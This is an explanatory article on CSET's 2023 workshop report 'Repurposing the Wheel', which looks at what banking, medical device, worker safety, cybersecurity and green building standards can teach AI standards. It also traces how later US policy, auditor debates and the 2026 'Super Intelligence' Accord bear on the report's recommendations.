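# Repurposing the Wheel: What a 2023 CSET Report Drew from Other Industries for AI Standards

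## What is the report, and how did its authors reach their conclusions?

*Repurposing the Wheel* is a workshop report on what the makers of AI standards can learn from older industries. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published it in November 2023. Its authors are Mina Narayanan, Alexandra Seymour, Heather Frase and Karson Elmgren. Frase led CSET's research on AI assessment, and Narayanan and Elmgren worked on the same subject there as research analysts. Seymour came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, which ran the workshops jointly with CSET.

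*Repurposing the Wheel* argues that AI policymakers can draw on other industries' experience with standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) alone has more than 24,000 standards, and banks, factories and hospitals have used standards for decades. The report focuses less on the technical content of standards than on who writes them, who checks that firms follow them, who pays, and how anyone finds out whether they work. It does not propose a technical standard for AI.

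### Standards and conformity assessment

A standard is an agreed rule, guideline or characteristic for a product or process, meant for common and repeated use. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) quotes ISO's plainer definition: "a formula that describes the best way of doing something." Many are voluntary consensus standards. Interested parties write them in an open process, and nobody has to follow them unless a law or contract requires it.

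A standard for bicycle helmets sets out how hard a blow a helmet must absorb and how a laboratory should deliver that blow. Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a helmet meets those requirements. A laboratory drops sample helmets onto an anvil (testing), someone examines helmets from the production line (inspection), and someone else reviews the factory's quality records (auditing). If the results are good, an independent certifier attests that the model meets the standard (certification). A separate body checks that the certifier is competent and treats every manufacturer alike (accreditation). Narayanan and colleagues point out that without accreditation, firms may choose the most lenient certifier.

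All of this works for helmets because people agree on what a helmet is and what it should do. Narayanan and colleagues give two reasons why AI standards were slow to emerge. First, AI has no universally agreed definition, which makes it hard to settle on how to measure it. Second, the technology changes quickly and its risks depend on how it is used, so a standard tied to one kind of system may soon be out of date, and one that suits an online shop may be useless for a weapon.

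The missing definition looks like the weaker explanation. US law has a definition, and President Trump's order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) refers to it. But a legal definition only settles which systems an order covers. It doesn't give engineers anything to measure, and measurement was the authors' concern. The difficulty of setting standards for a changing technology with many uses has lasted. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (June 2025), Roberts and Ziosi still saw "significant ambiguity" about what to standardise in advanced AI, when, and who should do it.

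### Five sessions, five sectors

CSET and CNAS convened a working group that met five times between July and October 2022. Its members came from universities, companies, nonprofits, and US and international government organisations. They had backgrounds in fields such as risk management, testing, defence and security, and most had applied that expertise to AI. Invited speakers presented the case studies. The five named in the report include a financial services lawyer, a physician, a former official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a safety executive from the waste industry.

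For each sector, the organisers tried to estimate how much time and effort each step of standard-setting takes, who needs to be involved, and where the process had gone well or badly. At the last session, the participants identified common themes and brainstormed about AI. The authors then turned those themes into findings and recommendations. They don't describe any vote, ranking or scoring.

The banking case covered the international bodies that identify banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The worker safety case covered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which Congress created in 1970 to set and enforce workplace standards, and which also helps firms comply. The organisers picked cybersecurity because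 it shares many of AI's difficulties, including adversaries, fast-changing methods and a shortage of skilled workers, but has more mature rules and guidance. The sustainability case was mainly about LEED, a green building standard that the U.S. Green Building Council, a private non-profit, writes and manages. In the medical device case, the speakers explained how the FDA sorts products into three risk classes and decides how much testing each needs.

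CSET lists six findings and eleven recommendations. The table shortens them and adds the sectors the authors drew on for each finding. "Systemic risk" in the first row is the risk that one entity's failure spreads to others that depend on it. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory agency in the Department of Commerce.

| Finding | Recommendations | Sectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
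| 1. AI risk assessment should examine how interdependencies affect systemic risk | (1) Critical infrastructure operators should track the interdependencies of their AI systems. (2) Guidance from the White House budget and science offices should make agencies identify risks from such interdependencies. | Banking, cybersecurity |
| 2. Testing and re-approval should match the risk and allow for changes over time | (3) The Defense Department should set thresholds for more rigorous testing of military AI. (4) Agencies should establish, and share, processes for re-testing systems that change. | Medical devices |
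| 3. Compliance assistance can help small and medium-sized businesses | (5) Congress should create a pilot AI Compliance Assistance Office in the Commerce Department. | Worker safety |
| 4. Third-party organisations can remove barriers to writing, following and tracking standards | (6) The White House budget office should direct a study on accrediting those who certify AI. (7) Professional organisations should set up funds for access to standards, whistleblower protection and anonymised risk reporting. | Worker safety, green building |
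| 5. Non-regulatory governance can support safe AI | (8) The United States should open G7 talks on an equivalent of FATF for AI. (9) NIST should run an online portal for technical developments that bear on standards. | Green building, cybersecurity, banking |
| 6. Coordination and regular efficacy checks keep standards effective | (10) Standard-setting bodies should hold biannual summits. (11) NIST should support testbeds to monitor whether AI standards work. | Worker safety, green building, cybersecurity |

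The findings on testing and on compliance assistance each rest on a single sector. Eight of the eleven recommendations assign work to the US government, one to Congress and seven to the executive branch, so most of the programme depended on the president's priorities.

### The executive order

The working group finished about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the report came out a year after that release. The speakers and participants were therefore discussing AI before chatbots had made general-purpose models widely known. The authors later added the passages on GPT-4, a model from March 2023.

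On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI, with more than 100 provisions. Within days, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, released a draft policy on federal agencies' use of AI. Narayanan and colleagues say they had completed many of their recommendations before the order, and they offer them as detail for carrying it out. They probably adapted parts of the report to the order and the draft policy in a hurry, since they date the OMB draft to 31 October, 1 November and 3 November in different places.

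Some recommendations relied on the order much more than others. Recommendation 1 relied on section 4.3 (Federal Register, 2023), which gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to incorporate NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. Officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making those guidelines, or parts of them, mandatory. The authors wanted the guidelines to include measurable indicators of interdependence, such as whether an operator could find a substitute for a given AI system, and these indicators might have become legal requirements.

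Recommendation 2 concerned guidance that Biden had commissioned in the same order, and the study in Recommendation 6 was meant partly to support the order's plans for checking vendors' claims about their AI. Recommendation 11 depended less on the order. The order provided for testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous and repeatable testing, but Congress had already authorised NIST to create some in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

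President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) contains the revoking order, number 14148, and Trump's letter reporting the revocation to the Speaker of the House. On 23 January, in another order, printed in the Federal Register, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance".

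The end of the order hurt some recommendations more than others. Recommendation 1 lost its best route to adoption when the instruction to move towards mandatory infrastructure guidelines lapsed. The plans behind Recommendation 6 lost their presidential mandate. OMB's guidance to agencies, the target of Recommendation 2, remained in place, but Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise it. The proposals for Defense Department thresholds, a compliance office, a FATF for AI and an online portal did not depend on the order.

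Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, describes policymakers in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia as shifting the focus of AI standards from mainly harm towards productivity and innovation, while still managing risk. Narayanan and colleagues wrote a good deal about harm, but they also presented standards as a way to make markets work and save small firms money. That part of their case probably has more readers now than it did in 2023.

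### What five workshops can establish

Experts can often explain things that official documents leave out. One speaker told the group that when regulators give banks a permitted range of debt, banks typically borrow up to the limit because that is most profitable. Participants also heard about past failures, such as the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device that caused significant harm after inadequate testing. These examples offer useful hypotheses and warnings to people designing rules for AI.

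Repurposing the Wheel does not measure which mechanisms work, because the working group did not compare firms or countries that use a mechanism with similar ones that do not. Narayanan and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell how much the LEED standard added, since developers already had commercial reasons to save resources and the public was already pressing for greener buildings.

The speakers' figures also need care. Speakers on worker safety said that an OSHA rule can take 10 to 12 years. The authors also cite the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and found an average of more than seven years for the period 1981 to 2010. Both figures can be right, since the first describes a slow case and the second an average, but they give rather different impressions of how long AI rules would take.

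The organisers also looked for sectors where standards were already well established, which left them without a failed attempt at standardisation to learn from. Banking and green building are odd choices for authors who worry about AI in weapons and critical infrastructure. A bank failure can ruin people and a poor building wastes energy, but unlike medical devices, neither field is safety-critical in the engineer's sense, where a malfunction directly kills or injures. Civil aviation and nuclear power, the obvious examples of industries that test heavily before use, are missing, and the authors do not explain why.

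### Microsoft's eight fields

Microsoft has since run a similar exercise that included both. Its *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* describes how, in December 2024, the company's Office of Responsible AI gathered independent experts from civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Three of these eight fields are also among CSET's five. Microsoft asked a narrower question, about testing alone, and published the experts' case studies separately, so readers can check more of the reasoning.

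Neither aviation nor nuclear power turned out to be a perfect template for AI. In Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a 2025 podcast series, the company's policy director Amanda Craig Deckard recalled that the team had hoped to find a field whose approach it could adopt, but agreed the day after the workshop that none fitted perfectly. Experts from single-purpose industries such as aviation could say fairly quickly where they set their risk thresholds, but experts on genome editing and nanoscience could not, because risk in their fields depends on the application, as it does with AI. Omitting aviation therefore probably weakened CSET's report less than one would expect, and the lack of another general-purpose technology may have weakened it more.

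The groups behind both exercises concluded that testing should reflect the context of use and continue after release. Craig Deckard said in Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* that pharmaceutical companies do not always carry out the tests regulators require after a drug reaches the market, partly because the incentives favour testing before entry and partly because regulators are short of resources. This is a warning for Recommendation 4, since the same could happen if an agency wrote a re-testing rule for AI. Both groups also worried about small firms, but Narayanan and colleagues want a government office to help these firms comply, while Deckard put more weight on standardised test methods that they can use.

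The clearest difference is over how easily a government can correct its mistakes. Narayanan and colleagues assume it has a good deal of room to do so. They would start the compliance office as a pilot and expand it later, and they expect standard-setters to get the first version of a standard wrong and fix it. Microsoft reports agreement across all eight fields that early design choices are hard to scale down or undo. Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in rules that start light, so its reading calls for some caution, though the experts it consulted were independent. If the experts are right, the choice of which industry to copy first matters more than Narayanan and colleagues allowed.

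## Which AI systems need the most testing, and when should they be tested again?

Narayanan and colleagues took their ideas about testing mainly from banking and medical devices. Bank regulators assess how much harm a bank's failure would do to everyone else, while the FDA assesses how badly a device could hurt a patient. The FDA also decides when a modified device needs a new review.

### How regulators score a bank

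The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank supervisors, scores the world's largest banks every year. The committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the current method, which dates from a July 2018 revision. The method has five categories, each worth 20% of the total score.

| Category | Indicators and their share of the total score |
| --- | --- |
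| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims across borders (10%), liabilities across borders (10%) |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system, liabilities within the financial system, securities outstanding (6.67% each) |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients, payments (6.67% each); underwriting, trading volume (3.33% each) |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |

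For each indicator, the Committee works out the bank's share of the total for all banks in the sample, which includes at least the 75 largest:

indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ total for the sample)

The indicators in each category combine into one score, and the overall score is the average of the five category scores. The Committee caps the substitutability score at 500 points because it found that this category affected the overall scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than it had intended.

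Suppose a bank has 3% of the sample's total exposures, which gives it 300 points for size. If it scores 150, 120, 100 and 130 in the other categories, its overall score is the average, 800 ÷ 5 = 160. That is above the cutoff of 130, so the bank counts as a global systemically important bank. The Committee sorts banks above the cutoff into buckets 100 points wide, and banks in higher buckets face higher capital requirements.

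Capital here mainly means shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Ordinary banks should have core capital worth 7% of their risk-weighted assets, which are assets adjusted for how risky each one is. For systemically important banks, the Basel Committee raises the target to between 8% and 9.5%. The bank in the example is in the lowest bucket, which has a 1% surcharge. If it had €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, it would need another €5 billion of core capital.

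The Basel Committee's score deliberately measures only the damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. The Committee also tells supervisors to leave the bank's riskiness out of any adjustment they make. Someone applying the method to AI would therefore learn which systems would do the most damage if they failed, but would still need ordinary testing to find out which are unreliable.

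### Do firms settle at the cheapest permitted point?

Narayanan and colleagues also concluded from banking that if a standard allows a range, its writers should expect most businesses to go to whichever end is most profitable. Their example is the standard for total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), the stock of capital and certain debts that authorities can write off or convert into shares when a very large bank fails. They describe this standard as a range of debt percentages, and they base their conclusion on the speaker's remark that banks borrow up to the limit.

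The Financial Stability Board (2015), the international body that wrote the standard, set a minimum for TLAC rather than a range. Banks must have TLAC worth at least 16% of risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18% from 2022. It must also be worth at least 6%, later 6.75%, of a broader measure of exposures that ignores risk. Some kinds of debt count towards TLAC, and more of that debt can make a failure easier to handle, so a high level of TLAC is not a sign of danger.

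The presenter or the authors may have had one of two real ranges in mind. Mondaq's *TLAC an additional capital requirement for G-SIBs* describes an earlier proposal for a minimum of 16–20%. The Financial Stability Board's *Review of the Technical Implementation of the Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity (TLAC) Standard* (2019) explains a 75–90% range in the final standard, within which authorities choose how much of its loss-absorbing resources a bank must place in advance in its important subsidiaries abroad.

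The lesson about incentives still holds, but less strongly. Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues (2026), in *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*, found that the actual capital ratios of 29 such banks were more alike than their requirements. If the banks held only the required minimum, their capital would vary about as much as their requirements do. Banks have good reason to keep a margin, since one that dips into its regulatory buffers faces limits on paying out profits. That margin can shrink, though. Six large US banks finished 2025 with their smallest buffers of total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) since at least 2022, according to *US G-Sibs ease off TLAC build as buffers plateau*.

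The systemic-importance score itself provides better evidence for the authors' suspicion. Most of its indicators measure a bank's position only on the last day of its financial year. *Global systemically important banks* (2024), a Basel Committee consultation paper, reports evidence that banks temporarily reduce some indicators at year-end to lower their scores. Because each score is a share of a total, this also raises the scores of banks that don't do it.

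Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, estimate that the scoring system causes about half of the year-end contraction in privately traded derivatives, or 3–5% of global activity a year. Their underlying working paper, *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (2024), uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in two groups over the same period. This is stronger evidence than a December fall in activity alone, which could have many causes. Three industry groups, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, dispute that the evidence for the Committee's proposal is robust. They represent firms that would bear the cost of new reporting, but the Committee also has an interest in its own framework.

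The Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end figures with averages over the year, preferably of daily values. The idea applies well to AI, because measurements from ordinary use are harder to manipulate than planned evaluations. A developer that knows when an evaluation will happen, and roughly what it will contain, can prepare a system for it.

Switzerland also encourages banks to make themselves easier to wind up than the rules require. According to the Financial Stability Board, Swiss authorities reduce the TLAC requirement for banks that do so by up to 4.3% of risk-weighted assets. An AI regulator could similarly require less testing of systems that an operator can quickly switch off or replace.

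### Flaws that pass from one system to another

Trouble spreads between banks through what they owe one another, and between software products through the components they share. In 2021, Executive Order 14028 directed NIST and the Commerce Department to issue guidance on securing the federal government's software supply chain. Narayanan and colleagues list several obstacles to carrying out the order. Suppliers differ so much that it is hard to standardise their security measures, there is no agreed definition of a "trustworthy" supplier, and governments that require data to stay within their borders can cut off information needed to assess software.

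AI models add to the problem. Local copies of an open-source model can pull updates from the original, so a malicious or careless change may reach many users quickly. Closed models can also pass on defects. "Repurposing the Wheel" gives the example of GPT-4, which supported Instacart's shopping assistant, a business tool called EinsteinGPT and Snapchat's My AI. A flaw in GPT-4 would probably have affected all three.

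This prediction is plausible, but "Repurposing the Wheel" cites no case in which a defect spread from GPT-4 and hurt people, only a catalogue of which products depend on which models. The harm would also depend on the product, since an invented fact matters less in a recipe than in a sales contract. A developer can improve every product built on a shared model by repairing that one model, an advantage the report does not mention.

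Under Recommendation 1, operators of critical infrastructure would publish their indicators of interdependence in profiles, which are versions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework adapted to particular uses. However, each operator knows only its own dependencies. A water company can find out whether it could replace its AI supplier, but not how many hospitals and power stations rely on the same one. Basel's method works because banks report the same data and the Committee adds up the totals. Without common metrics, nobody could calculate the concentration that makes an AI supplier systemically important, but Narayanan and colleagues leave these metrics for NIST or another agency to develop "in the future".

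Basel also puts the extra cost on the bank whose failure would hurt others. The AI equivalent of that bank is the developer of a widely used model, but under Recommendation 1 the developer's customers would do the work.

With the 2023 executive order no longer in force, the closest thing to this recommendation is a voluntary NIST profile for AI in critical infrastructure, which is at an early stage. Sheh and Stanley (2026) say in an April concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, that the profile will promote visibility across the AI supply chain and support rigorous testing. They want systems that fail safely, degrade gracefully and alert human supervisors when conditions worsen. One of their examples is a diagnostic assistant with an AI bill of materials, a list of its components.

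The concept note sets no indicators of interdependence. A bill of materials would help an operator trace a known flaw to its own equipment, but it would not show how many other operators have the same component. NIST could still add such an indicator, since Sheh and Stanley promise "measurable steps" and ask infrastructure operators and others for suggestions.

Recommendation 2 is simpler and probably more practical for a single agency, which could follow it without knowing what anyone else uses. Federal agencies would work through scenarios in which a supplier or a connected system fails, and write down in advance when to trigger a fail-safe, recall the system, shut it down or let a person override it.

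### How the FDA sorts devices

The FDA sorts devices into three risk classes, from Class I (lowest) to Class III (highest). Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally support life or sit inside the body, and could cause serious injury if they fail. Narayanan and colleagues explain that these devices must always be tested before and after the clinical stage, even if they closely resemble an existing product. The FDA allows quicker routes for low- and moderate-risk devices.

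New types of medical device would normally need a long review simply because there are no historical data on their safety. The FDA's De Novo pathway allows the agency to place a new device in Class I or II if there is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective.

The 510(k) route is for devices that resemble one already on the market, called the predicate. The manufacturer must show that the two are substantially equivalent, meaning that the new device has the same intended use and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no new concerns about safety or effectiveness. This works because engineers can usually trace a device's dangers to something specific. For example, an electric current above a certain strength can electrocute a patient whether or not the device has a new casing.

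The weakness is predicate creep. Each modification may be harmless compared with the previous version, but the changes can add up to a device very different from the one originally tested. They can also interact with each other. Some predicates never went through the present approval process because they were on sale before it existed.

One proposed remedy, described by the workshop's presenters, is to bar predicates more than ten years old. Narayanan and colleagues question it because older devices tend to be simpler, better understood and less likely to be recalled. Their objection is a good one, since the problem is the length of the chain between the tested device and the new one, and an age limit could force manufacturers to compare their products with a more recent device in that chain.

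### A classifier that gets worse one point at a time

A hypothetical AI classifier checks medical scans for a disease with 95% sensitivity, meaning it finds 95 of every 100 patients who have the disease. Under the rule for updates, a new version's sensitivity may be at most one percentage point lower than the previous version's.

| Version | Sensitivity | Change from predecessor | Change from original |
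| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 95% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 94% | −1 | −1 |
| Update 2 | 93% | −1 | −2 |
| Update 3 | 92% | −1 | −3 |
| Update 4 | 91% | −1 | −4 |
| Update 5 | 90% | −1 | −5 |
| Update 6 | 89% | −1 | −6 |

Every update passes, but among 1,000 patients with the disease, the sixth update misses 110, while the original missed 50.

A fixed baseline would catch this. If no version were allowed to fall more than two points below the original, the third update, at 92%, would fail. The developer would then have to improve it or apply for a new review.

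Chance makes comparing each update only with the version before it even less reliable. Suppose the developer tests each version on 400 patients with the disease. The standard error of a 95% result, which measures how much it might vary by chance, is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. A one-point loss from a single update is smaller than that, so a test of this size can't reliably detect it. The test could detect the full six-point loss if someone compared the sixth update with the original.

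A fixed baseline can only reveal declines in qualities that someone measured at the start. If the developer measured only sensitivity, a later version of a classifier could match the baseline while raising many more false alarms. Later versions may also become good at the particular test scans the developer keeps reusing, so the developer needs fresh cases as well as a fixed pass mark.

### Why substantial equivalence fits AI poorly

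Narayanan and colleagues give three reasons for doubting that the FDA's concept suits AI:

- Developers often change models gradually, through fine-tuning or learning in use, until the predicate is a poor point of comparison.
- Nobody understands AI well enough to predict reliably what a change in training data or model size will do. New risks may appear, and known ones may become more likely or more severe.
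- A system can behave differently without anyone deliberately altering its design. Two systems that looked equivalent before release may diverge once they meet different conditions.

Gradual change is the easiest problem to handle, because a fixed baseline deals with much of it. Unpredictability is harder. For a conventional device, a reviewer can look at what has changed and work out which dangers to test for. With AI, a small technical change may affect something that no one thought to test, so the size of the change is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. *Repurposing the Wheel* recommends that NIST and others study how incremental changes affect safety, in the hope of finding usable thresholds for re-approval.

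The last reason is a case against relying on approval before release, whatever the comparison. An unchanged classifier may perform worse after a hospital installs new scanners or begins to treat older patients, and only monitoring in use would reveal the decline. In the related area of AI security, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, using the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuous monitoring and updating as the security model.

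US device law already had a partial answer when "Repurposing the Wheel" appeared, although the report does not discuss it in its account of medical devices. In December 2022, Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the updates it intends to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application each time.

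Congress also guarded against predicate creep within these plans by fixing the baseline in law. A later device may use as its predicate only the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one updated under the plan. The plans suit a developer that knows roughly what it will change, such as one that retrains a scan classifier on new data every year. They would suit a general-purpose chatbot much less well, because its developer can't list all its uses or the tests for each.

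### Re-testing in federal agencies

Recommendation 4 would apply the same thinking to the government's own AI. Agencies would monitor systems that affect people's safety or rights, have humans review them at least once a year and after significant changes, and write down which changes require a new test. They would also share these procedures, so that agencies such as the FDA and the National Institutes of Health don't each have to develop their own.

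Part of this has become government policy. In April 2025 OMB issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced the Biden administration's guidance on agencies' use of AI. It covers "high-impact" AI, which broadly means systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it afterwards and prepare an impact assessment that includes plans for reassessment. Senior AI officials can waive these requirements for particular uses.

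The memorandum leaves much of the difficult work to each agency. It instructs agencies to plan a reassessment but doesn't specify whether to compare the new version with the previous one or the original, and the outcome in the classifier example depended on that choice.

### Why cost is a poor guide for military AI

The Defense Department has traditionally based the amount of testing on a programme's cost or how the department acquires it. At the time of the report, a system that would cost at least $3.065 billion to procure, in 2020 dollars, counted as a Major Defense Acquisition Program. Such programmes get more test planning, more resources and closer oversight.

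Price is a reasonable guide to which ships and aircraft need the most testing, because expensive systems are usually important ones. Narayanan and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold for AI. A cheap, easily acquired program can misclassify an object or give a commander bad advice, and the consequences may be unrelated to its price. In Recommendation 3, they therefore ask the department to set thresholds specific to AI.

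*Repurposing the Wheel* does not specify those thresholds, but its case studies suggest some. Thresholds modeled on Basel's method would depend on how many units rely on a system and how quickly they could replace it, while thresholds modeled on the FDA's classes would depend on the worst injury a failure could cause. Either approach would cover a cheap targeting aid used across the armed forces, which a cost threshold would miss.

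The Pentagon already had one trigger of this kind. Its Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, based on what the weapon can do without a human operator. It also calls for further testing after changes to a system. But the directive governs weapons, so it doesn't cover software that only advises a commander. *Repurposing the Wheel* gives faulty decision support as one of its two examples of how cheap AI could do serious harm.

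## How can firms be brought to follow AI standards?

A testing rule has little effect if firms can't afford to follow it or lose nothing by ignoring it. Narayanan and colleagues looked for ways to get firms to comply without relying on penalties alone. Their suggestions range from free government advice to public lists of offenders.

### OSHA's advisers and inspectors

OSHA uses different staff to enforce its rules and to help firms follow them. Its compliance officers inspect workplaces, usually without notice, and can issue citations and fines. Its compliance assistance specialists run seminars and workshops for small businesses, trade associations and local unions. A factory owner can ask a specialist about a dangerous machine without risking a fine.

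In fiscal year 2022, OSHA's specialists carried out more than 6,200 outreach activities that reached 2.7 million people, according to agency figures that Narayanan and colleagues cite. That is about 435 people per activity, so most of them probably heard general guidance rather than advice about their own workplace. The figures don't show whether injuries fell.

Firms can get individual help from OSHA's consultation programme, a free service that state governments run for smaller businesses. At an employer's request, a consultant visits the site and looks for hazards. The consultant doesn't report violations to enforcement staff. OSHA suspends inspections until the case closes, and the employer must correct the hazards by then.

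The protection has limits that Narayanan and colleagues leave out. Under the programme's federal regulations (29 CFR part 1908), OSHA postpones only scheduled inspections. It can still investigate a death, a worker's complaint or an imminent danger, and consultants must refer employers who fail to correct serious hazards for enforcement. Any AI version would need similar exceptions, or a developer could request a consultation after an accident and keep inspectors out while it cleaned up.

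### A compliance office with few rules to explain

Compliance is hardest on small firms because much of the cost is fixed. Narayanan and colleagues cite a European Union impact study, which put the cost for a small business at roughly €200,000 for one high-risk AI product. The estimate assumes the firm still has to set up a quality management system, which is a documented set of procedures for designing and checking products. That amount is 10% of annual revenue for a firm with revenue of €2 million, but only 0.01% for one with €2 billion.

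Outside reviewers add to the cost of following standards. BSI, the UK's national standards body, charged medical device makers about $280 an hour to audit quality management and about $480 an hour to review technical documents. At that rate, fifty hours of document review would cost about $24,000.

Recommendation 5 proposes a pilot AI Compliance Assistance Office for the Commerce Department, which would hire technical experts and get to know companies before regulation arrived. The office could save a small firm some consultants' fees, but the firm would still have to build its quality system and pay its auditor.

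Congress does not appear to have created the office, which would have had little to do so far. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Some states have passed binding rules, but these may not cover the firms the office is meant for. The new Illinois audit law, for example, covers only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

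OSHA's consultants also offer firms that accept a visit relief from inspections they might otherwise face. A Commerce office with no inspectors behind it could offer only information. Its most useful early clients would probably be American firms that sell AI in Europe, where binding rules exist. That would suit the U.S. Commercial Service, which helps American companies export and is where *Repurposing the Wheel* suggests placing the office.

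### Why developers adopted LEED

The LEED green building standard was voluntary when it began. Property developers adopted it to show the quality of their buildings, and because buildings that use fewer resources cost less to run. The federal government later used LEED as a baseline for building and renovating its own facilities, so developers who wanted that work had to meet it.

AI developers share only some of these motives. A certificate could help sell a model, and a government could require one before buying. But a safer model doesn't reduce its owner's bills the way better insulation does, so purchasing rules would have to provide more of the incentive.

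Wide adoption doesn't prove that LEED reduces emissions much. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2014 University of California, Berkeley study by Mozingo and Arens, which found that LEED buildings caused 50% less greenhouse gas than conventional ones through water use, 48% less through solid waste and 5% less through transport. These percentages apply to separate sources, so their average isn't the total reduction. If a conventional building caused 80 tonnes of emissions through transport, 10 through water and 10 through waste, the LEED version would save 4, 5 and 4.8 tonnes, or about 14% of the total. None of the three figures covers heating, cooling or lighting.

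In a 2019 study, *Energy and water efficiency in LEED*, Greer and colleagues examined how well LEED points track climate outcomes. Narayanan and colleagues cite it as evidence that the link may be weaker than people had thought. The two studies are compatible, because LEED buildings may emit less on average even if extra points are a poor guide to the size of the reduction. Developers choose which points to pursue and have reason to pick the cheap ones, much as banks reduce the figures that regulators count. An AI certificate that gave equal credit for a policy document and a difficult safety test would give AI firms a similar incentive.

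The workshop's presenter also criticized LEED for ignoring how a building operates over its full life. An AI certificate issued only at release would have the same gap.

### Who checks the certifiers?

A firm that wants a certificate usually chooses the certifier and pays the fee. If one certifier fails three applicants in ten and another fails one in twenty, a firm with doubts about its own product will prefer the second. Customers can't easily tell the two certificates apart, so the strict certifier loses business without earning a better reputation, which gives it a reason to become more lenient.

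Accreditation counters this because someone other than the paying client judges the certifier. An accreditation body can examine a certifier's files, check its staff's qualifications and watch it conduct an audit. If the body withdraws accreditation, the certifier's work loses much of its value to clients. The UK Accreditation Service already accredits certifiers for several schemes that monitor carbon emissions.

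Recommendation 6 is for the White House budget office to commission a study of how to accredit AI certifiers. Narayanan and colleagues would normally give the job of accreditation to existing accreditation bodies, but they name professional associations for engineering and computing as an alternative. The alternative is risky because an association that also certifies AI would be judging its competitors. CertifAIEd, their example of a new AI certification service, belongs to the IEEE, a professional association of engineers.

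Accreditors can now assess AI certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006, a standard published in 2025. It sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, the procedures by which an organisation governs its AI. But a company can have well-run procedures and still release a model that helps someone break into a power station, and certifiers who are good at reviewing procedures may not know how to test for that.

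### Six companies look for auditors

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's official name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are now carrying it out. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
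- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

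The deadlines are in an awkward order, since a company may hire an auditor a month before it has settled the standards for the controls the auditor will assess. Because these standards are internal, the company also has a large say in how hard they are to meet.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls within a narrow scope. The firm's report is favourable, and customers take it as an endorsement of the whole system, although the firm never looked at some of the major risks. The firm may also have helped design the controls.

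Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review, with accreditation "where appropriate". Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones, which is the lenient-certifier problem from the auditor's side. Both auditors have an obvious commercial interest, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Narayanan and colleagues, who had no audits to sell, made the same argument three years earlier.

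People outside the audit business had already proposed tests of independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared 11 days before the Accord. Its conditions would bar AI companies from owning or governing their evaluators, doing other significant business with them, or making payment depend on the findings. Evaluators would have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, and could publish their findings after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details. An unwelcome result would not end their funding.

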